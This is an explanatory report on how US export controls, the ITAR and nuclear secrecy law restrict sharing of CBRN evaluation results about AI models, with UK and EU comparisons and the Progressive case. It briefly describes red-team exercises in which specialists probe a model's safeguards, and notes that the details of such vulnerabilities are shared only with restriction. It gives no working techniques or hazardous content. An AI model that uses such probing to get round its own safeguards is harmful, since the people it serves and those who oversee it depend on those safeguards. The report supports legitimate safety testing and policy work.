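# Legal Barriers to Sharing Weapons-Relevant Findings about AI Systems

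## What a weapons-relevant finding is and who needs to see it

Developers, the companies that train and offer advanced AI models, test whether those models can help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Governments run similar tests. These structured tests are called evaluations. Weapons-relevant findings are the results, transcripts, test questions and reports from evaluations that show what an AI system can or cannot contribute to making or using a weapon. United States law may treat some of this material as controlled information, and the holder may then need a license before showing it to a foreign colleague, a tester abroad or an allied government.

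The findings already affect what companies release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Outsiders who want to judge or learn from these decisions depend on how much of the evidence the companies can and will share.

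### How an evaluation runs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, which software usually grades. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes two benchmarks, LAB-Bench and VCT. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures, and VCT has 322 questions, written by virologists, about practical laboratory know-how. In a red-team exercise, people (often specialists) play the adversary in live conversation with the model, adapting their approach as they look for ways past its safeguards. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

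Testers often work on a version of the model that does not yet have its safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish such a study, risk inadvertently violating national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore avoid the dangerous task and measure help with a harmless procedure instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, so the law affects what evidence they collect even before they consider sharing it.

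An uplift study by Amazon shows the stages in order. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, first defined what would count as a worrying result. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 participants, none of them experts in the relevant science. The participants drafted attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some had only public tools such as web search, some had the model from the start, and a third group planned for a day without the model and then revised with it. Specialists scored each plan four to six times for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans had model help. The model counted as giving material uplift only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for plans written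 from scratch and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then added training data aimed at the weaknesses the study had found and updated its content filter. When it ran the evaluation again, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are expert judgments of written plans, because nobody could ethically carry them out.

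A study like this leaves behind the test questions and any answer keys, the model's answers, conversation transcripts, the participants' plans, the scoring guide, the scores, notes on which safeguards failed and how, and a report that draws on all of it. Several companies may handle this material before anyone considers publishing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

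### Conclusion, method and hazardous content

These products differ greatly in what a malicious reader could do with them, and it is useful to separate three layers of information.

The conclusion is the judgment that a model did or did not pass a threshold. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a threshold marks the point at which a model's biological capabilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. Companies publish conclusions routinely. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but noted uncertainty. That conclusion does not teach anyone how to make a weapon. A conclusion can still do harm if it names a model that is both unusually good at producing hazardous answers and poorly protected, because malicious readers then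 know which model to use.

The method covers how many questions the testers asked, who graded the answers, which version of the model they used and how hard they tried to draw out its capabilities. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for what a public report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, is more cautious. It proposes publishing the general design of a test, restricting in-depth methods to trusted networks of experts, and keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within those networks or private. Practice still varies, however, and Amazon has published its participant groups, scoring scales and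 decision rules.

The hazardous content is what an attacker would want: correct answers to dangerous questions, the better attack plans, a working way around a safeguard. A single document can hold all three layers. McCaslin and colleagues print a made-up test item with the pathogen's name and roughly a thousand words of the answer blacked out, next to a statement that the question is of about average difficulty. The reader learns what kind of test it was but not the hazardous details.

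Legal trouble usually comes from the hazardous content. US export rules cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a listed pathogen or toxin (the exact legal tests vary). A detailed protocol may help someone do that, but a percentage score does not. The testing method can raise the same problem, so labeling a file "methodology" does not settle its legal status. An answer key, for example, is part of the method but also lists the correct answers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes a case in which a US testing firm shares its testing protocols with a British employee of an AI company, and the protocols themselves reveal how to turn a biological agent into a weapon.

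### Who needs which layer

Colleagues inside the company fix the problem, and they often need to see the hazardous content to do so. Whoever wrote Amazon's new training data had to know what the model had been helping people with. Staff further from the work can manage with less detail. In its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promises to give summaries to employees with ordinary clearance, with highly sensitive information removed.

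Outside testers check the company's claims. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that full internal reports and transcripts let testers see whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model or inadequate testing. Their scale runs from this full disclosure down to a bare assurance, such as the one OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Charnock and colleagues accept that transcripts can reveal hazardous information, and suggest redaction, strict security requirements and non-disclosure agreements. These measures protect the company's secrets and reduce the danger of a leak, but they do not replace an export license where the law requires one.

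The US government can compare a model's answers with knowledge that companies lack, because much of the relevant data on weapons is classified. To do this, it needs the answers themselves, not just a conclusion about them. Anthropic lists a red-team exercise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the biological tests in one of its system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. CAISI is the US government body that tests models under voluntary agreements. National security agencies may also need to know about a failed safeguard so they can prepare for misuse of the model.

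An allied government's institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can vouch for findings that a developer withholds from the public. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent body of this kind, and publish that body's statement about them. This only works if the institute receives the material that is too dangerous to publish, which is also the material most likely to need a license. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with national AI safety institutes.

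A technique for getting past one company's safeguards may also work on a rival's, and the rival needs the technique itself to reproduce the failure and repair it. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. But the reporting tiers it published that month would restrict the details of a specific vulnerability to the affected companies, the evaluators and the security agencies until someone has fixed it or a set time, perhaps a year, has passed. Before then, other developers could learn that some model is open to attack, but not which one or how. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it withholds the details when a rival with the same flaw would have most use for them.

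The public, including scientists and legislators with no special access, needs the conclusion and enough of the method to judge it. McCaslin and colleagues argue that this evidence helps governments avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and gives society time to prepare defenses. They consider it especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a company often cannot reverse their release. Almost nobody argues that the general public needs the hazardous content.

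### Export control in outline

Export control is a system in which a government requires permission before certain goods, software or information go to certain countries, organizations or people. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has, since November 19, 2026, required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States and the parties meet reporting conditions. Whether an exporter needs a license therefore depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. This rule covers chips and data centers. It also removed a separate control on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Evaluation results fall under different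 controls on biological, chemical and military information, and under those controls an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American tester in Washington emails controlled results to a British colleague in California, the law treats the email as an export to the United Kingdom, known as a deemed export.

Most of the restrictions come from two sets of US rules. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Information that may need a license before a foreign person receives it is called "technology" under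 the EAR and "technical data" under the ITAR. A foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. The term also covers any organization not established in the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the EAR as more flexible, with license-free routes to many allied countries, while the ITAR require authorization for nearly every transfer to a foreign person. Neither covers information that is already public, but a confidential test result normally isn't public. A separate secrecy law covers nuclear weapons information.

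Export controls prohibit some transfers and can discourage others that are lawful. If a document plainly contains controlled information and the recipient plainly needs a license, sending it without one is an offense. Often both points are unclear. The EAR also prohibit US persons from giving support that "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons, and a researcher who coaxes a model into describing such work might wonder whether the rule applies to her. Bloomfield and colleagues think that it should not, but note that BIS has issued no guidance to confirm this. A cautious lawyer may then advise against a lawful test or transfer. The agency's posture affects this caution even when the rules stay the same, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reports that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Delay can also discourage sharing, since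 a first license can take a month or more, and Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of two Claude models had about a week. Companies also withhold findings for reasons largely unrelated to export law, such as protecting trade secrets or fear of instructing an attacker, so readers can't tell from a gap in a published report whether export law caused it.

### Three views of the rules

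Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls obstruct safety testing because many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals and licenses take longer than companies are willing to wait. OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House in October 2025, when it asked for general authorizations, which are standing permissions to conduct CBRN testing without applying for a separate license.

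Another view is that export controls rightly apply to AI developers, because giving controlled information to a foreign user through a public chatbot may itself be an export. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this, and expect companies that take the liability seriously to test their models more carefully.

Advocates of publication reply that a safety claim deserves little trust if only the company and its chosen partners can examine the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers publish their methods and results, and give anything too dangerous to publish to an independent body.

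## How US export rules apply to an evaluation result

All three views assume that the law restricts some findings. Whether it restricts a particular finding depends on what the document contains, whether that information is already public, who will receive it and whether an exception covers the transfer. Officials did not write the regulations with AI evaluations in mind, so a company has to fit its transcripts and answer keys into categories meant for blueprints, pathogens and laboratory equipment.

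### Which agency's rules apply

A company should start with the ITAR, because BIS's scope rule excludes from the EAR anything that the State Department alone controls. In biology, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) sets the boundary between the two at weaponization. It rewrote Category XIV of the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of military items. A strain of a dangerous pathogen stays under the EAR unless someone has modified it, genetically or physically, in listed ways that they know or can reasonably expect to make it more effective as a weapon.

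Commenters on the draft asked the department to consider the purpose of the research as well. The department refused because it did not want a control based on intent. It also refused to exempt work funded by the National Institutes of Health and other civilian agencies, and it defended applying the category to both the agents and information about them. An AI tester's protective purpose therefore does not take her material out of the ITAR, though it may help her get a license.

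The division between the ITAR and the EAR is different in chemistry. Category XIV lists the main chemical warfare agents by name, so information about how to make one can fall under the ITAR whether or not the agent has been modified. Many precursor chemicals stay under the EAR, as do some industrial chemicals that armies once used as weapons, such as chlorine. An evaluation that covers both fields can easily produce one file controlled under the ITAR and another under the EAR.

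The ITAR's controls apply whether or not the exporter produces defense articles (items on the Munitions List), according to *Part 125—Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). An AI developer with no military business is therefore subject to the same controls as a missile manufacturer if it holds the same kind of information.

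A company that is unsure whether export rules cover a result can ask the government, but it may have to ask two agencies. Only BIS can determine whether something falls under the EAR, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), that determination does not affect any other agency's rules. Even after a favorable answer from BIS, the company needs a ruling from DDTC to settle whether the ITAR applies.

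### What counts as controlled information

Under the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, the ITAR control information required for the design, development, production, operation, testing or modification of a defense article, among other activities. The eCFR's *§ 120.43 Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* counts design research and design concepts as development, and these come before anyone has built anything. A model's detailed proposal for turning a pathogen into a weapon could therefore be technical data even though the modified pathogen does not exist.

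The same definition excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and basic descriptions of what a defense article is for. These exclusions cover most of what a company would put in a public summary.

Under the EAR, control depends on whether the information is "required" for a listed item. This covers only the part of the information that is peculiarly responsible for the features that put the item on the list. The test works well for machine tools, which are listed by level of precision, because a lawyer can ask which drawings make that precision possible. It is harder to apply to a toxin, which is listed by name. Information becomes specific enough to control somewhere between an undergraduate laboratory technique and a complete production method, but the regulations don't define the threshold.

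Whether a license is required also depends on the activity the information concerns. BIS's *Part 742* requires licenses for technology for producing or disposing of listed pathogens and toxins. A transcript about producing a listed toxin fits this description, but one about how a fictional attacker might choose a target does not. Other rules, described below, still apply to anyone who knows that a recipient is working on a weapon.

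An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary to make a controlled item, whether a person or an AI system created it. This seems right, since neither definition refers to an author.

Answers that contain errors are harder to classify. Models often give answers that are partly wrong, and a procedure that would fail is not, on a plain reading, required for producing anything. But a ten-step answer with one mistake may still contain nine steps of controlled information. The company also can't tell how much of an answer is correct until an expert has graded it, and the grading adds information. Once a virologist has corrected the mistakes in a transcript, the reader no longer has to work out which steps are sound, so the corrected version may be much closer to a usable protocol than the raw one and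 more likely to need a license. A company that wants to share results with foreign colleagues therefore has a reason to separate the scores from the corrections.

### Why confidential results rarely count as published

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified information is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Putting it in an open library, distributing it at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough.

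Confidential test results usually don't count as "published" under the rule, because the company has not made them available to the public and the people who receive them promise not to pass them on. Such a promise is the kind of restriction the rule covers, so a transcript shared on those terms with fifty trusted testers in five countries is still unpublished.

The exclusion, however, applies to information, not documents. If a model has only repeated a passage from a textbook, that passage is already published, and marking the transcript confidential does not bring it back under control. A company could in principle have an expert compare each step of an answer with the open literature and share whatever is already there. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can combine what it has learned in new ways, and the combination may itself be new controlled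 information. They do not say how new a combination has to be, and the rule sets no threshold. A transcript that combines twenty published facts into a single working method is therefore a hard case, and it is also the case that evaluators most want to find.

US export rules allow researchers to send a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, or to organizers of open conferences, if they intend to make it public once it is accepted. A company preparing an open paper on its testing methods can use this rule, but not for the details it plans to leave out. The rule therefore does not cover the sensitive details that McCaslin and colleagues would give to an independent body, since those are never meant for publication.

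The EAR also exclude fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its staff that signing a confidentiality agreement about their research, or letting a sponsor decide which results they may publish, would make the work subject to export control. Most outside testing of AI models happens on these terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, which may be the only way to persuade a company to share its transcripts. But these agreements remove the exclusion that would otherwise let the tester share the results with foreign colleagues.

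The ITAR's equivalent, the public domain, is narrower. Berkeley Lab's summary lists information available through bookstores, open libraries, patents, and conferences in the United States that the public can attend. It also lists fundamental research, but only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, which excludes AI companies. The EAR expressly count posting on a public website as publication, while the ITAR refer to public release after approval by the responsible government agency. A company can therefore rely on publication under the EAR simply by publishing, but it may need approval first under the ITAR.

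Unlike the EAR's exclusion, the eCFR text exempts technical data from licensing even if nobody publishes it, once the responsible agency has cleared it for unlimited distribution. A developer could ask an agency to clear a description of its testing methods and, if the agency agrees, share it with foreign evaluators without putting it on the internet. The exemption is of little use for hazardous content, since an agency would have to be willing to let anyone in the world read it.

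### How nationality matters

Suppose the information is controlled. The next step is to find out who will receive it and which country the law assigns them to.

An email abroad is an export to the country where the recipient is. For a deemed export, which happens inside the United States, the EAR use the recipient's latest citizenship or permanent residence, as Berkeley Lab explains. The ITAR count every country where the recipient holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A Canadian engineer who used to be an Iranian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR. The difference is large because Iran is one of the countries for which DDTC generally denies applications.

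A Canadian with a green card can read the transcript on the same terms as an American, but a Canadian on a work visa may need a license. A company therefore has to know each person's immigration status, not just their nationality, before it assigns them to a test.

Showing or describing controlled information to someone can count as a release, even if no file is transferred. Berkeley Lab lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples, and Part 125 requires a license for the oral, visual or documentary disclosure of technical data, including by telephone. In a red-team exercise, several specialists often watch the same conversation with a model on a shared screen. If one of them is a foreign person and the model produces controlled information, the release may happen before anyone has read the answer and decided whether it needs a license. Companies can reduce this risk by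 choosing participants according to the test's topic instead of reviewing the transcript afterwards.

### Exceptions for allies

The two regimes differ most in how they treat friendly countries. For most listed pathogens and toxins, the EAR require no license to send production technology to countries in Country Group A:3. These are the members of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinate their controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues count 43 members, including most Western allies, and think this may be enough for companies whose foreign testers mostly come from those countries.

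Two toxins are an exception to the rule for Australia Group countries. BIS requires a license to export the technology for producing or disposing of them to every country, expressly including Canada and the United Kingdom. One of them is ricin, according to an eCFR passage on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both are on the convention's Schedule 1, which may explain why BIS treats them more strictly than other toxins. Ricin is an obvious subject for an evaluation, and Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian researcher at an AI company who designs prompts about making it. If the answers contain controlled technology, the rule for Australia Group countries would not cover her, so even the more convenient of the two regimes would require a license.

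If a license is necessary, BIS reviews the application individually and will deny it if the export would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. Otherwise it weighs factors such as the stated use, the recipient's reliability and ability to store the material securely, and the importing country's own export controls. A safety test by a well-run laboratory in an allied country should do well on these criteria. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, BIS and DDTC can both issue authorizations that last several years and allow repeated transfers to named foreign parties, so a company with a stable team of testers would not need to apply separately for each transcript.

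The EAR also have license exceptions, which allow transfers that would otherwise need a license. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, License Exception GOV permits exports to a foreign government agency that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefense, for that agency's official use. An institute such as the UK AI Security Institute seems like a natural candidate. But the exception covers official cooperation and not commercial use, so a company would have to establish that testing its own product before launch counts as official cooperation. That would be easier to argue if the two governments had agreed on the test than if the company had simply invited the institute to take part.

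The ITAR have nothing like the A:3 rule for biology. They do have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that these leave out controlled information about biological agents. The general exemptions in Part 125 are also a poor fit for an AI company:

- A US university may disclose unclassified technical data to a full-time foreign employee who lives in the United States throughout the job, provided it warns the employee in writing not to pass the data on. A company has no such exemption.
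- An exporter may disclose data on a written request from the Department of Defense. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its request would not be enough.
- A contract with any US agency can provide for an export, but not if the data reveal the details of how to design or produce a defense article. The transcripts that matter most would reveal exactly that.

The Defense Department exemption is the most promising of these. If defense officials wanted an allied laboratory to examine a dangerous answer, they could ask the developer in writing to disclose it. But a developer that has just discovered a problem can't use the exemption unless the department makes that request.

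### Americans who may be assisting a weapons program

The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* controls conduct, whereas the rules discussed so far control information. It bars US persons from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license from BIS. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such work. The prohibition on supporting nuclear weapons work has the same structure but exempts work in listed countries.

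CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, explains two features of this rule that might surprise a tester. First, "US person" includes anyone physically in the United States, so the Canadian employee in San Francisco is a US person when she writes a transcript, even though she is a foreign person when she receives one. Second, the exclusion for published information does not help, because the rule controls what people do rather than what information they use, so an American who helps a weapons program using only library books still violates it.

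Bloomfield and colleagues hold that testing a model does not count as support. The best argument for their view is that if nobody is designing or making a weapon, there is no weapons program for the tester to support. The word "design" complicates this argument, because a tester who gets a model to describe a new pathogen has, in a loose sense, obtained a design, and a cautious lawyer can't point to any sentence in the rule that excludes it.

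No license exception applies to the rule's weapons prohibitions. The rule expressly excludes American law enforcement and intelligence operations, but only from a separate set of restrictions on semiconductors. On a literal reading, even government testers therefore have to rely on the common-sense argument that a test is not a weapons program. It is also somewhat unclear whether the rule covers purely domestic work. CSET lists work done entirely within the United States, with no foreign persons involved, among the activities that export controls do not or could not reach. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, read the rule as covering biological weapons work in the United States as well as abroad, and its wording ("in or by any country or destination worldwide") seems to support them.

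A good-faith tester still seems unlikely to be prosecuted, because the rule applies only to someone who knows that their work may assist a weapons program. CSET explains that in the EAR's related rules on weapons end uses, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. A company's virologist who tests a model so that engineers can fix it has no reason to expect that a weapons program will benefit. That changes if she sends the graded transcript to a stranger who won't say why he wants it. Under a similar rule on exports, the sender of any item, listed or not, needs a license if she knows that the recipient will use it for a chemical or biological weapon.

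BIS can also resolve the uncertainty by informing a person that a particular activity needs a license because it could involve prohibited support. It may do this orally at first if it sends written notice within two working days. Such a notice to one company is called an is-informed letter. A company that hasn't received a letter can't treat that as permission, because the general prohibition still applies.

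Section 744.6 does not require a BIS license where another agency already requires one. The most relevant case is the ITAR's control on defense services, which covers training or assisting a foreign person in making or using a defense article. An American specialist who explains to a foreign colleague why a model's plan for a weaponized agent would fail, and what would have worked, may be providing such a service. She would then need authorization from DDTC instead.

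### One transcript and five recipients

Suppose an American tester at a company in San Francisco has a confidential, unclassified transcript in which a model gives accurate, unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin. Five people or organizations want to see it. The EAR apply to the transcript unless it describes a form of the toxin modified for use as a weapon, in which case the ITAR apply.

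| Recipient | EAR: most listed toxins | EAR: ricin and the other toxin controlled to all countries | ITAR: a weaponized form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US official, a citizen in Washington | No license | No license | No license |
| Canadian employee in San Francisco, without a green card | No license | License | DDTC authorization |
| Indian contractor | Probably no license, if BIS lists India in Country Group A:3 | License | DDTC authorization |
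| UK AI Security Institute, London | No license | License, unless License Exception GOV applies (unsettled) | DDTC authorization, unless the Defense Department requests the disclosure in writing |
| Public website | No license to post; whether section 744.6 applies is unsettled | No license to post; whether section 744.6 applies is unsettled | Government approval; the effect of posting without it is unsettled |

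Sharing the transcript with the US official is the easy case, because giving information to an American in the United States is not an export. If she wants to forward it to a counterpart in London, her agency has to find a legal basis for the transfer. The company's right to show her the transcript does not provide one.

The Canadian employee can work on most toxins without a license, but she needs one to work on ricin or a weaponized form of any toxin. A company that learns this halfway through an evaluation has to remove her from some of the conversations or wait for a license.

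India joined the Australia Group in 2018, so the contractor's position under the EAR should be the same as the Canadian's. But the license requirement depends on which countries BIS lists in Group A:3, so a company should check the current list instead of relying on India's membership. Under the EAR, the transfer counts as an export to India whether the contractor works in Bengaluru or in California on a visa.

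For most toxins, the UK AI Security Institute is in no better position than a private Canadian citizen, even though it is a government body. Its official status matters only for ricin and the other toxin in the same category, where License Exception GOV might apply. Under the ITAR, it needs authorization like everyone else.

The rules give their strangest result for a public website. Posting information on the open internet is one way to publish it under the EAR, so a company may be free to post ricin instructions for everyone but not to show them privately to a single Canadian employee. Relying on this would be very unwise. The exclusion for published information reflects a judgment that the government should not license ordinary scientific publication, and does not mean that BIS considers the information harmless. The company would also risk violating section 744.6, which has no such exclusion.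 It could argue that posting something for everyone is not a service to any weapons program and that it did not know such a program would benefit, though the second argument becomes weaker as the instructions get better.

The company can still send all five recipients the bare conclusion that the model exceeded a threshold.

### Passing the transcript on from Britain or the European Union

US restrictions still apply after a lawful transfer to London. Under the ITAR, the institute may not send technical data to another country, or disclose it to a national of another country, without DDTC's written approval. Sharing the data with a French researcher on its London staff could therefore require separate approval. The EAR have a similar concept, which Berkeley Lab calls a deemed re-export, but it matters less for most toxins because France is also in the Australia Group.

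The institute must also obey British law. The Export Control Order 2008 requires a license to send listed military technology out of the United Kingdom, whether on paper or electronically. Its military list includes technology for biological agents modified for use as weapons. Most dual-use technology is on a separate list in an older EU regulation, 428/2009, which Britain kept in its own law when it left the EU. In Northern Ireland, the current EU regulation applies instead.

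Annex I of European Union Regulation 2021/821 lists pathogens, toxins and the technology required to produce them, largely following the same Australia Group lists as the EAR. A company in Paris generally needs an authorization to send listed technology outside the Union, and "export" includes sending an email, making a file available online to someone abroad, and describing the technology over the telephone. Transfers between member states usually need no authorization, except for a short list of the most sensitive items in Annex IV. A standing authorization called EU001 covers many exports to close partners, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but excludes some sensitive items. The regulation does not cover weaponized agents, which each member state controls under its own law on military exports.

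Neither the EU nor Britain has a general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. A British tester in London can usually show controlled information to an Indian colleague in the same room without an export license if only British law applies. The ITAR may still forbid this if the transcript came from San Francisco. Much of the difficulty for allied institutes therefore comes from American rules that still apply to information abroad. An institute that runs its own test in London and produces its own transcript may have more freedom to share it with its staff, but American team members remain subject to section 744.6 wherever they work, and the British tests may use American answer keys.

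Both systems also have rules for suspected weapons programs, which cover more than the listed items. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter needs authorization for unlisted items if the authorities have told it that the items may be intended for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities. The regulation also controls technical assistance connected with these weapons, including assistance to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the EU. The British order covers transfers by any means, including conversation. It can apply inside the United Kingdom if the person sharing the technology knows that someone intends to use it for such a weapon abroad.

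European and British law also exclude information in the public domain, which they define much as the EAR do, as information people can obtain without restrictions on further dissemination. If a British institute keeps an American company's transcript confidential, the transcript is therefore controlled under British law for the same reason it was controlled under American law. To send it to a partner institute in Canada, the British institute may need a British license or a general license that covers the technology, and also American permission if the transcript is about ricin or a weaponized agent.

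## Nuclear secrecy and classified information

Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which applies regardless of the reader's nationality. The export rules allow a developer to show a toxin transcript to an American official, but sharing a transcript about nuclear weapons can cause legal trouble even between two Americans.

### Information that may be secret from creation

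The Act's category for nuclear secrets is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched above 0.711 percent in the isotope uranium-235. The category excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from it. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires the government to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

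Under Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, so a company's private answer key about a toxin is not a state secret, however dangerous it may be. The definition of Restricted Data has no such limit. On a literal reading, if a student works out a feature of a weapon design from library books, her notes are secret as soon as she writes them, unless the government has already declassified that feature. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

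The Energy Department's own rules are more restrained. *Can information generated by private entities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the department to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do this, and only in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the notice doesn't have to reveal any details.

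It is unclear whether the Secretary's decision makes the information secret or only confirms that it already was. The words "may classify" suggest that the decision makes it secret, but the eCFR also requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine "whether" private information "is classified", which suggests that it already was. The difference matters to a developer that finds a worrying transcript months before hearing from the department. It would be risky to assume that the transcript is unclassified in the meantime, because the criminal law on disclosure refers to Restricted Data and does not mention a written decision.

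### When an AI model produces it

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced model might produce Restricted Data by drawing inferences from public sources, even if nobody designed it to do so (*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, 2024). Congress did not write the Atomic Energy Act with this possibility in mind. The Act and its regulations answer some of the questions it raises, but the other answers have to be inferred.

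The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully". This presumably includes a developer whose servers store a transcript containing such data and a tester who has a copy. It is less clear whether it also applies to the model's weights. The statute covers any "model" that incorporates Restricted Data, but in 1954 that word meant a physical model. A prosecutor could still argue that weights incorporate the data if the model can reproduce it on request. If a court agreed, the statute would cover every copy of the model as well as the transcript.

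Federal law partly determines who may read the transcript. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data to any person with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in that way. This implies that a tester who shows the transcript to an American engineer so that the engineer can block the answer commits neither offense. Sharing it with an allied institute is riskier, because the statute covers an advantage to "any foreign nation", and a friendly government could gain one from learning about weapon design.

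Storing the transcript is not in itself a crime under the statute. The offense of acquiring Restricted Data requires the same intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so a company that discovers such an answer in its logs has probably not committed it. If the Secretary then classified the answer, however, an ordinary cloud server with foreign administrators would be unsuitable for storing it. The prudent course, again by inference, is to restrict access immediately and keep the transcript until the government has had a chance to see it.

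No official source tells a developer without clearances how to recognize Restricted Data. The definition gives only broad subjects, and the detailed guides that government reviewers use are often classified. A developer can treat every specific answer about weapon design as possible Restricted Data, but it will then withhold a lot of harmless physics. The developer also can't make the most important distinction, between a correct answer and a plausible mistake.

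Bullock and colleagues also consider whether the Energy Department could regulate the models themselves, by declaring that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data and requiring a permit for them. They think this is somewhat unlikely without new legislation, partly because a court might treat the permit requirement as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The existing permits would also be a poor fit for weapons testing, since according to the eCFR they give access to Restricted Data for civil uses.

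### United States v. Progressive

The government has once asked a court to apply the Act to information that a private citizen claimed to have gathered from public sources. In February 1979, freelance writer Howard Morland completed an article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that official secrecy about the hydrogen bomb did not protect the country and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

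On February 27 the Energy Department received a copy of the article from the magazine's managing editor, who asked it to verify the technical details. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), two officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. The department asked the magazine not to publish those parts and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

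The government argued that Morland's article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. Its broader argument, which is the important one for AI, was that even facts from the public domain could become secret if someone combined them in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Morland's success in writing the article did not mean that its contents were available to everyone. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, supported the government in an affidavit, saying he did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programs knew the design concepts in the manuscript.

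The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the same information and that other countries already had it or could get it. They also argued that the First Amendment did not allow the government to block publication in advance based on conjecture.

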